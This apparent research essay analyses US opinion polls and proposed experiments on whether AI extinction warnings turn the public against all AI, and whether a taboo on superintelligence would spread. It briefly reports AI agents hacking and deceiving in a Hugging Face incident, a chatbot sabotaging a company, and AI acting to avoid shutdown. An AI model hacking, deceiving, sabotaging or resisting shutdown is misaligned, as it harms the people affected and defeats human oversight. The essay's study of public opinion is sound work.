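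People may not judge superintelligence and ordinary AI separately, because those who warn about superintelligence often argue from the behaviour of current systems. In the Hugging Face incident, an existing model hacked and deceived, much like the saboteur in Manoli and colleagues' story. If people do judge the two separately, news of that incident should damage opinion of ordinary AI more than an abstract argument about superintelligence would.

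Many people may also not distinguish today's chatbots from superintelligence. When Pew Research Center asked 5,119 Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. A warning about "AI" could therefore make many people think of ChatGPT. Even the word "superintelligence" would prevent this only if people don't use it for all AI. Anthis and colleagues found that one in five Americans believed some AI was already sentient, which most experts regard as a future possibility.

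Finally, because of the affect heuristic, extinction warnings might leave someone with a bad feeling about anything called AI, even if they understand that superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

### An experiment to test the hypothesis

Researchers could randomly assign 4,000 people to four groups of 1,000, each of which reads a text of the same length:

- a neutral text about the history of calculators;
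- a warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, with no mention of existing systems;
- the same warning, supported by examples of today's chatbots misbehaving;
- a report of a chatbot sabotaging a company, with no mention of extinction.

Everyone would then rate how much they trust various products and how willing they would be to use them. These could include a translation app, a route planner, an AI weather forecast, a program that reads medical scans, a chatbot and software that screens job applicants. The researchers should ask about AI in general only at the end, because asking earlier could lead people to lump the products together. They should also include something unrelated to AI, such as lifts, to check whether a gloomy text lowers ratings of everything.

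The table shows what should happen to the product ratings, compared with the group that reads about calculators.

| Text | If people think of superintelligence as separate | If people treat AI as one thing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about superintelligence only | No change | Fall |
| Warning supported by today's chatbots | Fall | Fall |
| Report of sabotage by a chatbot | Fall | Fall |

The first row is the main test. If that warning lowered ratings of chatbots but not of weather forecasts, people might be extending their distrust to the products most like what the warning describes. They would not be treating all AI alike or judging superintelligence entirely separately from other AI.

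With groups this large, finding no change would be meaningful. If the ratings use a seven-point scale and have a standard deviation of 1.6, an estimate of zero would rule out a fall of more than about 0.14 points. For comparison, the sabotage in Manoli and colleagues' second study worsened the moral rating of AIs in general by 1.10 points, also on a seven-point scale.

The researchers would also have to ask participants how likely they think extinction is. If the warning didn't raise their estimates, unchanged product ratings might only mean that they didn't believe it.

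## Do people who fear extinction want all AI stopped?

Polls from September 2026 suggest that most Americans who think AI could destroy humanity don't want to stop all AI. The evidence is indirect, because pollsters rarely publish how people who fear extinction answered the policy questions. Those questions also tend not to distinguish clearly between four demands.

| Demand | What would happen to the AI people use now |
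|---|---|
| Regulate AI | It would stay, under stricter rules |
| Slow AI | It would stay and improve more gradually |
| Ban superintelligence | It would stay and could improve up to some limit |
| Stop AI altogether | Companies would stop developing it and might have to withdraw it |

Only a demand to stop all AI would fit the backlash claim, which is that warnings of extinction make people reject all AI. A pause is hard to place in the table because its effect depends on what companies must pause and for how long. A six-month pause on the most powerful models would only slow AI, but a pause until someone proves AI safe might never end.

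### Polls about a pause in 2023

After Musk and others called for a temporary halt in March 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the idea, using three different wordings. Between 58% and 61% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, and 19% to 23% opposed it. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a similar poll of 2,444 Americans, which Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

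Elsey and Moss tried to make their question more neutral. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Elsey and Moss told theirs only that "some" had, and added the view of leaders who disagreed. They think these differences may explain why they found less support. But one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause, so hearing the other side can't be the whole explanation.

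Answers to other questions were less stable. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss put the figure at 48%. Their survey offered more answer options, and they suspect that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" made people imagine hostile machines.

Elsey and Moss also found that people who thought AI more likely to cause extinction within 50 years were more supportive of a pause, even after adjusting for their other opinions of AI and for traits such as age and party. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. The link between expecting extinction and wanting an AI regulator modelled on the FDA was weaker and not robust. These are correlations, but Roniger's experiment suggests that warnings cause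 some of the support for a pause.

But fear of extinction can't explain most of that support. Only 22% of adults thought extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely, so at least 29% of adults (51 minus 22), more than half of those who supported a pause, didn't think it that likely.

Similar arithmetic shows that many people who expected AI to be beneficial also wanted it regulated. Elsey and Moss estimated that 70% of adults wanted an FDA-style regulator for AI and 48% expected AI to do more good than harm. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% of adults held both opinions.

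### Who would ban superintelligence

The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked separately about expert-level AI and superhuman AI, both of which go beyond everyday chatbots. Expert-level AI could work independently and match skilled professionals on a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing illness or running a company's strategy. Superhuman AI corresponds to what others call superintelligence.

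The figures below come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the sponsor's summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives separate figures for the two cautious answers about superhuman AI, which the sponsor combined into 64%.

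| When should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |

At least 13% of adults would therefore rule out superhuman AI for good but not expert-level AI. The survey didn't ask about stopping all AI, but anyone who wanted that would presumably also say companies should never develop expert-level AI. Since 17% said so, that is a rough upper limit on the share of Americans who wanted all AI stopped in autumn 2025.

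Many people who would bar superhuman AI also see good reasons to develop less powerful systems. The most popular argument for expert-level AI was curing diseases, which 83% of adults called a good reason to develop it. Since 30% would never allow superhuman AI, at least 13% of adults hold both views, or more than two in five of those who would bar it. The true share is probably higher, because 13% is the overlap only if everyone who rejected the disease argument also wanted the ban.

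Opinion of superhuman AI itself was mixed. Two-thirds thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. But 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it. Even if that 66% included everyone who would never allow superhuman AI, it also included another 36% of adults who did not want a permanent ban. Some of them may consider extinction a good reason not to develop it and still think it very unlikely.

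Americans who knew more about AI gave more weight to both its benefits and its risks. Bryson Gillette scored people on whether they could tell which of 16 things AI can already do. Among high scorers, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 79% thought extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Among low scorers, the figures were 68% and 48%. This is the reverse of the pattern behind the affect heuristic, in which people who see more risk in a technology see less benefit. But people who already believed alarming things about AI had an advantage on the test, because scoring well required knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down.

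The results suit the survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, which opposes superintelligence but favours controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. It released the survey alongside a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. (The institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.) Respondents read that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", that critics warn of "extreme risks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits. This description could have made people more cautious about superhuman AI, but it is less likely to have made them keener on AI that cures disease.

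### When a ban is a permanent ban

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, about twice the share who told Bryson Gillette that companies should never develop it. Opinion may not have changed much, because Bryson Gillette also offered a middle option, development only after safety is confirmed, which 34% chose. Adding the 30% who said "never" gives 64% of adults, almost the same share as supported a ban in 2023. Many people who support a ban in polls may therefore mean a ban that ends once someone shows the technology is safe. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, so the close match is partly luck.

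People are also likely to agree with several policies when they rate each one separately. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. At least 37% must have supported both, even though a pause would rule out slow development. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Agreeing with a policy in this format may mean only that it sounds reasonable.

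Support is even harder to interpret when a proposal combines several demands. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Of the voters polled, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it.

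A voter who wanted only the regulator, or only the pause, might still have said yes to the whole bill. Its definition of superintelligence probably raised support too. The bill would ban systems that can both surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, and few people want a machine they can't turn off. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), but a person can want that and still want the systems built.

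People's views also depend on who would build the AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of those voters may object mainly to the companies. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, people preferred international scientific organisations and government regulators, and technology companies came fourth.

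A survey experiment could measure how much support for a ban depends on its scope. Researchers would ask one random group about banning superintelligence, another about banning anything more powerful than today's AI, and a third about banning all AI. Having half of each group read an extinction warning first would also show whether the warning increases support for all three bans or only for the first.

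### What the Politico poll can and can't show

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, asking how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

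On policy, 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Landymore reports that the choice was between pausing because AI is already advanced enough and continuing to build powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Blaze Media describes the second group more strongly, as wanting AI development to continue "unabated". Choosing a pause is not the same as wanting all AI stopped, since someone who thinks AI is already advanced enough may be content with the AI that exists.

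To know whether people who see the risk want a pause, we would need a cross-tabulation, a table showing how each group in one question answered the other. Blaze Media and Landymore break the answers down by 2024 vote but not by perceived risk. The totals for each question give only the minimum and maximum share of people who could hold both views.

| Share of all adults | If the overlap is as large as possible | If it is as small as possible |
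|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk and choose a pause | 48% | 11% |
| See at least a moderate risk and don't choose a pause | 15% | 52% |
| Choose a pause without seeing that much risk | 0% | 37% |
| Neither | 37% | 0% |

Therefore, at least 15% of adults (63 minus 48), give or take a few points for sampling error, saw a risk that AI will destroy humanity but didn't choose a pause. Among those who saw the risk, the share who chose a pause could be anywhere from 17% (11 out of 63) to 76% (48 out of 63).

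The low end is hard to believe because it would require everyone who saw little or no risk to want a pause. Elsey and Moss found in 2023 that people who thought extinction more likely were more in favor of a pause. If people who saw the risk in 2026 were at least as likely as everyone else to choose a pause, the range narrows to between 48% and 76%. That means about a quarter to a half of those who saw the risk did not choose even a pause.

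The totals don't show that anyone who saw the risk wanted development to continue, because the 15% could all be among the 22% of the sample who answered "don't know". People who fear extinction but are unsure what to do about it would probably react differently to a campaign for a ban than people who accept the risk for the sake of the benefits.

The breakdown by vote suggests that people's views on policy depend on more than fear. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% chose a pause. Among Trump voters, 60% saw the risk and 44% chose a pause, while 40% wanted to continue. International competition may be one reason. Nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same research.

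Public First also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, 45% to 51% wanted a pause and 31% to 40% wanted to continue. Americans were more likely than average to think humanity's destruction almost certain (17% compared with 12%), but about as likely as the others to want a pause. The most frightened people may therefore account for little of the support for a pause, though a comparison of six countries is weak evidence about individuals.

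### Slowing AI without stopping it

YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September 2026. Very few chose the option of stopping AI completely, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). People preferred to slow AI down, although most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people will use AI to harm others. On balance, they thought AI creates more problems than it solves.

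CBS News gives two explanations. Most Americans think the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China does, and they expect it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Slowing AI while staying ahead of China would be difficult unless China slows down too, but a person who wants both is clearly not asking for an end to AI.

Public First finished its interviews for Politico the day before YouGov began, so the two polls can be combined to estimate a missing cross-tabulation. Suppose that the "very few" adults who want AI stopped completely make up at most 10% of the public, and that all of them are among the 63% who see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Then at least 53% of adults see the risk and don't want AI stopped completely, which is 84% of those who see it. If CBS News used "very few" to mean 20%, the figure would still be 68%. The estimate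 assumes that both samples represent the same public and that people would have answered the same way in either survey. It also counts people who see only a moderate risk, and those who think humanity is almost certainly doomed could be much keener to stop AI.

Other polls from that autumn also found that people want both control and progress. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that in a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). At least three in ten must have given both answers.

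People often want AI restricted for reasons that have little to do with extinction. CBS News found that worry about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, conducted from 9 to 13 October 2026, two-thirds said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So at least about half of those who wanted more regulation didn't see a high risk. Although 57% called AI bad for society, 50% said it was good for them personally.

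In the same poll, 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. Fear of extinction can't be the main reason either, since at least half of the opponents didn't see a high risk of it. Stopping construction would still restrict AI more broadly than a ban on superintelligence, because a data centre that could train a superintelligence could also run software that reads medical scans.

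## How opinion moved as the warnings reached a mass audience

The survey experiments measured immediate reactions to a single message. Since 2023, Americans have repeatedly heard extinction warnings, and have also heard people call those warnings nonsense. Polls that repeat the same question can show how opinion changed over that time. They can't prove why it changed, but they can provide evidence against some explanations. If opinion of AI got much worse before a burst of warnings and stayed level afterwards, that burst probably didn't cause the decline.

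### What months of warnings might do

No study appears to have given people extinction warnings repeatedly over several weeks, or to have measured how long the effect of one warning lasts. This matters because the total effect of many warnings depends heavily on how quickly each one fades. Suppose that one warning lowers opinion of AI by 1 point on a 100-point scale and that people hear one a week. If half of the remaining effect fades each week, the total approaches:

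1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points

If only a tenth fades each week, it approaches:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points

An experiment with a single warning would find a drop of 1 point in both cases. If the warnings stopped, most of the accumulated drop would disappear within a month in the first case and within about five months in the second. The calculations also assume that the tenth warning is as persuasive as the first. That is unlikely, because people who have already accepted or rejected the argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

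Politicians could make the effect larger or smaller. Many voters follow their party on issues they know little about, so a warning that a party adopts may persuade people who would never have read the original argument and put off the other party's supporters. In September 2026, the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, were both calling for federal action on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. ABC News reported that Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Replies like his could weaken the warnings' effect, much as a hopeful sentence about AI seems to have offset an alarming one in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment.

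### The warnings of 2023

Pew Research Center was one of the few pollsters regularly asking Americans about AI before the pause letter of March 2023, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives results for every year from 2021. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Most of those who changed their answer had probably been equally concerned and excited before, since that group shrank by 10 points and the mainly excited group by only 5.

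The 14-point jump came in the year of the first mass warnings, as the backlash claim predicts. But ChatGPT also became widely known that year and gave people other worries, such as cheating and job loss. With one survey a year, Pew can't separate the two causes. A change of wording may also explain a little of the long-term rise. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and mentioned recognising speech and pictures. That wording sounds less threatening than "artificial intelligence" alone.

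On 3 April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46% of the 20,810 adults in a YouGov (2023) poll were very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. (A follow-up YouGov poll found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried even more people.) Over the next two months, Hinton left Google and the statement on extinction appeared. Yet in November, 43% of the 1,989 adults in another YouGov (2023) poll were concerned. With samples this large, concern is unlikely to have risen between the two polls.

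A year later the figure was 36%, according to the website MarketingProfs. Opinion of AI in general improved too. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023, when Gallup first asked, to 31% in 2025. Many of them had become neutral, since the share who saw equal harm and good rose from 50% to 57% (Gallup, 2025).

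| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |

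The Gallup and YouGov figures are consistent with the warnings of 2023 having a temporary effect, but also with people getting used to ChatGPT. Either way, nine points of improvement in two years is hard to reconcile with the idea that a burst of warnings stigmatises AI permanently. Pew's figure hardly fell, though, so some of the unease of 2023 lasted. People can believe that AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about having more of it in their lives.

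YouGov's figures also deserve less trust than Pew's or Gallup's. Roser leaves out polls like YouGov's because anyone can sign up for the panel, whereas Pew and Gallup recruit theirs at random. Any bias from open sign-up would affect a trend less than a single figure if it stayed constant, but the people who sign up in 2025 may differ from those who signed up in 2023.

### The rise between the two waves

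Opinion of AI then got worse again, mostly before the warnings of September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's figure for harm rose from 31% to 39% between May 2025 and May 2026. YouGov (2025) found the sharpest change, with the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rising from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked again around the start of April 2026.

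Americans used AI more as their opinion of it worsened. In Quinnipiac's two polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. So a negative view of AI doesn't necessarily lead to the refusal to use it that critics fear when they compare it with nuclear power.

In one survey series, by contrast, the public became more optimistic about AI. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that ranks companies on how they treat workers and society, found that the share of the public who expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in autumn 2025 to 70% in April 2026. People may dislike what AI is doing now and still expect it to turn out well. But Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found more pessimists than optimists in 2026, so the way Just Capital asked the question probably explains part of its result.

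Extinction warnings continued between 2023 and September 2026. Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute released its call for a ban on superintelligence the following month. Both may have contributed to the rise that Gallup and Quinnipiac found, but they came too late to explain the rise that YouGov found.

In YouGov's polls, fear of extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, while general opinion of AI worsened. Over the same three months, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and strong concern about dependence on technology, loss of creativity and loss of face-to-face contact rose by about as much. Fear of extinction added to other concerns rather than replacing them, as Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines, although something other than warnings could have raised all of these concerns.

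### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 reached a wide audience. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Blaze Media reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written an essay in favour of slowing down. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

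The same poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The 3-point rise is about 1.6 times its standard error of 1.9 points. If opinion hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap of 3 points or more, up or down, about one time in nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the estimate even less certain. Reuters/Ipsos would need roughly 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 3 points.

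Suppose the rise was real and came entirely from people who had followed the news. In August, 64% of Americans did not think AI's impact was negative. If 69% of those people later followed the news, they made up about 44% of the public, and 3 points is about a fifteenth of that. So roughly one in 15 of the people who heard the news, and who weren't already negative, would have changed their minds. (The August poll may have missed some of the damage, because many people had already heard about the hacking by then.)

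Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found no rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good, which was 53%, compared with 55% in March. If the September poll was about as large as the March one, which had 1,397 respondents, the interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. Averaging the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac changes gives a rise of half a point, with an interval from about −2 to +3, but this treats two different questions as measures of one attitude. Quinnipiac also has no reading between March and September, so opinion could have improved over the summer and then worsened again.

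Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The list of questions that Quinnipiac repeated in March doesn't include this one, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The question was also mildly worded, since the 73% includes people who were only "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" be a threat. The 38% who were very concerned are closer to the 33% who told Ipsos in October that the risk of extinction was high.

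Reuters/Ipsos does have an earlier figure for a similar belief. In a poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The share who accepted the basic claim had barely changed from a year earlier, even after weeks of headlines about extinction. Some of those who already accepted it may have become more frightened, which a yes-or-no answer can't show.

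This makes September 2026 a poor test of the backlash claim. If the warnings hardly changed what people believed about extinction, they were unlikely to change opinions of translation software. The polls do show that a month of very prominent warnings can pass without a large drop in general opinion of AI, at least when most people have already heard the argument.

Opinion of AI didn't collapse, though comparing different pollsters' figures could easily suggest it did. Gallup found 39% of people negative about AI in May 2026, and Ipsos found 57% negative in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. But Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose, while nearly everyone in the Ipsos poll said AI was either good or bad for society.

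### Democrats and Republicans move apart

The national figures don't show the growing gap between the parties. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, Roser reports, the figures were 49% and 56%.

The gap between liberals and conservatives in fear of extinction has widened. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among conservatives barely changed over three years of warnings. The rise among liberals is still compatible with the flat Reuters/Ipsos figure, because much of it could have happened before August 2025.

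AI used to be less partisan than other scientific subjects. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a panel of American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025. They found that ideology and choice of media predicted views of climate science and of science in general much better than views of AI science. Respondents thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences.

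Pew found a gap between Democrats and Republicans in June, before the September argument began, so Trump's dismissal of the warnings probably didn't cause the split. His longstanding support for the industry is a more likely cause, since it gives Democrats a reason to oppose AI and Republicans a reason to defend it. By 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But CBS News found in the same week that views of AI didn't closely follow party, so the split may depend on which question pollsters ask.

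If the parties keep moving apart, months of warnings could change Democrats' opinions more than any experiment predicts and leave Republicans' opinions unchanged. Democrats might also come to dislike AI because they see it as a Republican cause, including uses that have nothing to do with superintelligence. That distrust would be general, but party loyalty would have caused it, and the warnings would be only one of the things the parties disagreed about.

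### Other reasons to distrust AI

When pollsters ask about particular dangers, people rate several of them higher than extinction. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54% that inequality would grow, compared with 33% for extinction. Job loss was already among the main reasons for concern that Americans gave Pew in 2021.

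Opinion of AI also declined as pessimism about jobs grew. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, slightly more than the share expecting harm did. Gallup found that both views grew most among adults under 30. In one year, the share of them who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

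Jobs can't explain everything, though. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47% between 2024 and 2026, even though the share expecting job losses rose slightly. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while opinion of AI's effects on society got much worse. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025. If worry about jobs drove the change in opinion, it must have been mostly worry about other people's jobs.

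Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose between the statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives and the statement that it threatens their quality of life through "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in the first survey to 49% in January 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%. (The article dates the first survey to both 2020 and August 2023, so the speed of the change is uncertain.) The second statement doesn't mention extinction, so the harms it lists seem to have been enough to turn many people against AI. But people put off AI by extinction warnings might also have chosen it, because it was the more negative of the two.

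Data centres provide the best evidence on whether anger about one issue spreads to AI as a whole. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Interviewing the same people twice makes a change easier to detect, because differences between two samples can't cause it. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 12.5 points (95% interval 9.0 to 16.1). The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, and the 95% interval excludes a rise of more than about 2.3 points.

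People therefore became much more hostile to data centres without becoming noticeably more hostile to AI. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, had guessed something similar, calling fear of extinction and opposition to data centres "two distinct channels of opposition". The Annenberg panel covered only four months and one issue. People can also easily separate a local nuisance like a data centre from AI itself, and the risk of extinction may be harder to separate. Still, if extinction warnings affected opinion in the same way, people could become much more opposed to superintelligence without turning against AI in general.

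Environmental objections to AI have also grown, independently of extinction warnings. In a September 2026 Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

Annenberg's respondents also said what effect they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. These are five of them:

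| Area | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

The first two rows come from the February–March survey and the rest from June–July. Annenberg asked about each area only once, so the answers can't show whether a particular concern, such as fear for children, caused opinion to worsen. They do show that before September's warnings, most Americans already had several reasons to think badly of AI, and that most of them still expected it to benefit medicine.

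Incidents are the hardest cause to separate from warnings. The people who gave warnings in September cited the hacking of Hugging Face, and their warnings drew more attention to it. Most people seem to worry more about humans misusing AI, however. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Distrust of AI companies was widespread well before September. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for that question. Its closest earlier question was whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and the share who said they didn't rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. Gallup has asked since 2023 whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly.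 The share with at least some trust was 21% that year, 31% in 2025 and 27% in May 2026, so about 73% had little or none four months before Quinnipiac's poll. The comparison is rough because most businesses use AI but don't build it, but it suggests that trust in the leaders of AI companies was already low when their own employees began resigning in alarm.

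## How far a taboo on superintelligence would spread

A taboo is a shared norm under which people regard an action as unacceptable, not merely as costly or illegal. Building superintelligence is not yet taboo. Leading AI companies say they want to build it, and President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But some campaigners want a ban, and a successful campaign might also create a taboo. That taboo might cover only superintelligence, or it might spread to useful AI.

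### What a taboo adds to an attitude

The best-known modern example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. She studied how American leaders made these decisions and concluded that many had come to believe a civilised country doesn't use the bomb. Some of them resented the taboo, and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state for most of the 1950s, wanted to get rid of it.

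A taboo depends on what people expect of one another. An executive who privately dislikes the idea of superintelligence may still build it if she expects that her rivals will and that nobody will blame her. Under a taboo, she would expect her engineers to resign and her friends to be ashamed of her if she built it, and she would expect rival firms to hold back for the same reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, was partly an attempt to create such expectations. Its stated aim was "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

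Polls mostly record private opinions. Pollsters seldom ask respondents what they think other people would condemn, or whether they would think less of a friend who took a job building superintelligence. The engineers, executives and officials whom a taboo would have to restrain are also too few to show up in a national sample.

Public opinion and official restraint can differ widely. In a 2015 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about six in ten Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would save American soldiers' lives. Either the nuclear taboo is weaker than Tannenwald thought, or it is stronger among the people who would give the order than among the public. If the second explanation is right, public support for a ban on superintelligence could exist without a taboo that restrains the companies, and vice versa.

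### Why it might stay narrow, and why it might spread

The argument for a narrow taboo has three premises: people can tell superintelligence from the AI they use, they value ordinary AI enough to defend it, and the officials and scientists who uphold the taboo apply it only to superintelligence. Surveys of the public bear only on the first two, because they can't show how officials and scientists would behave. People judge AI differently depending on what it is used for, and Americans' use of AI grew even as their opinion of it worsened.

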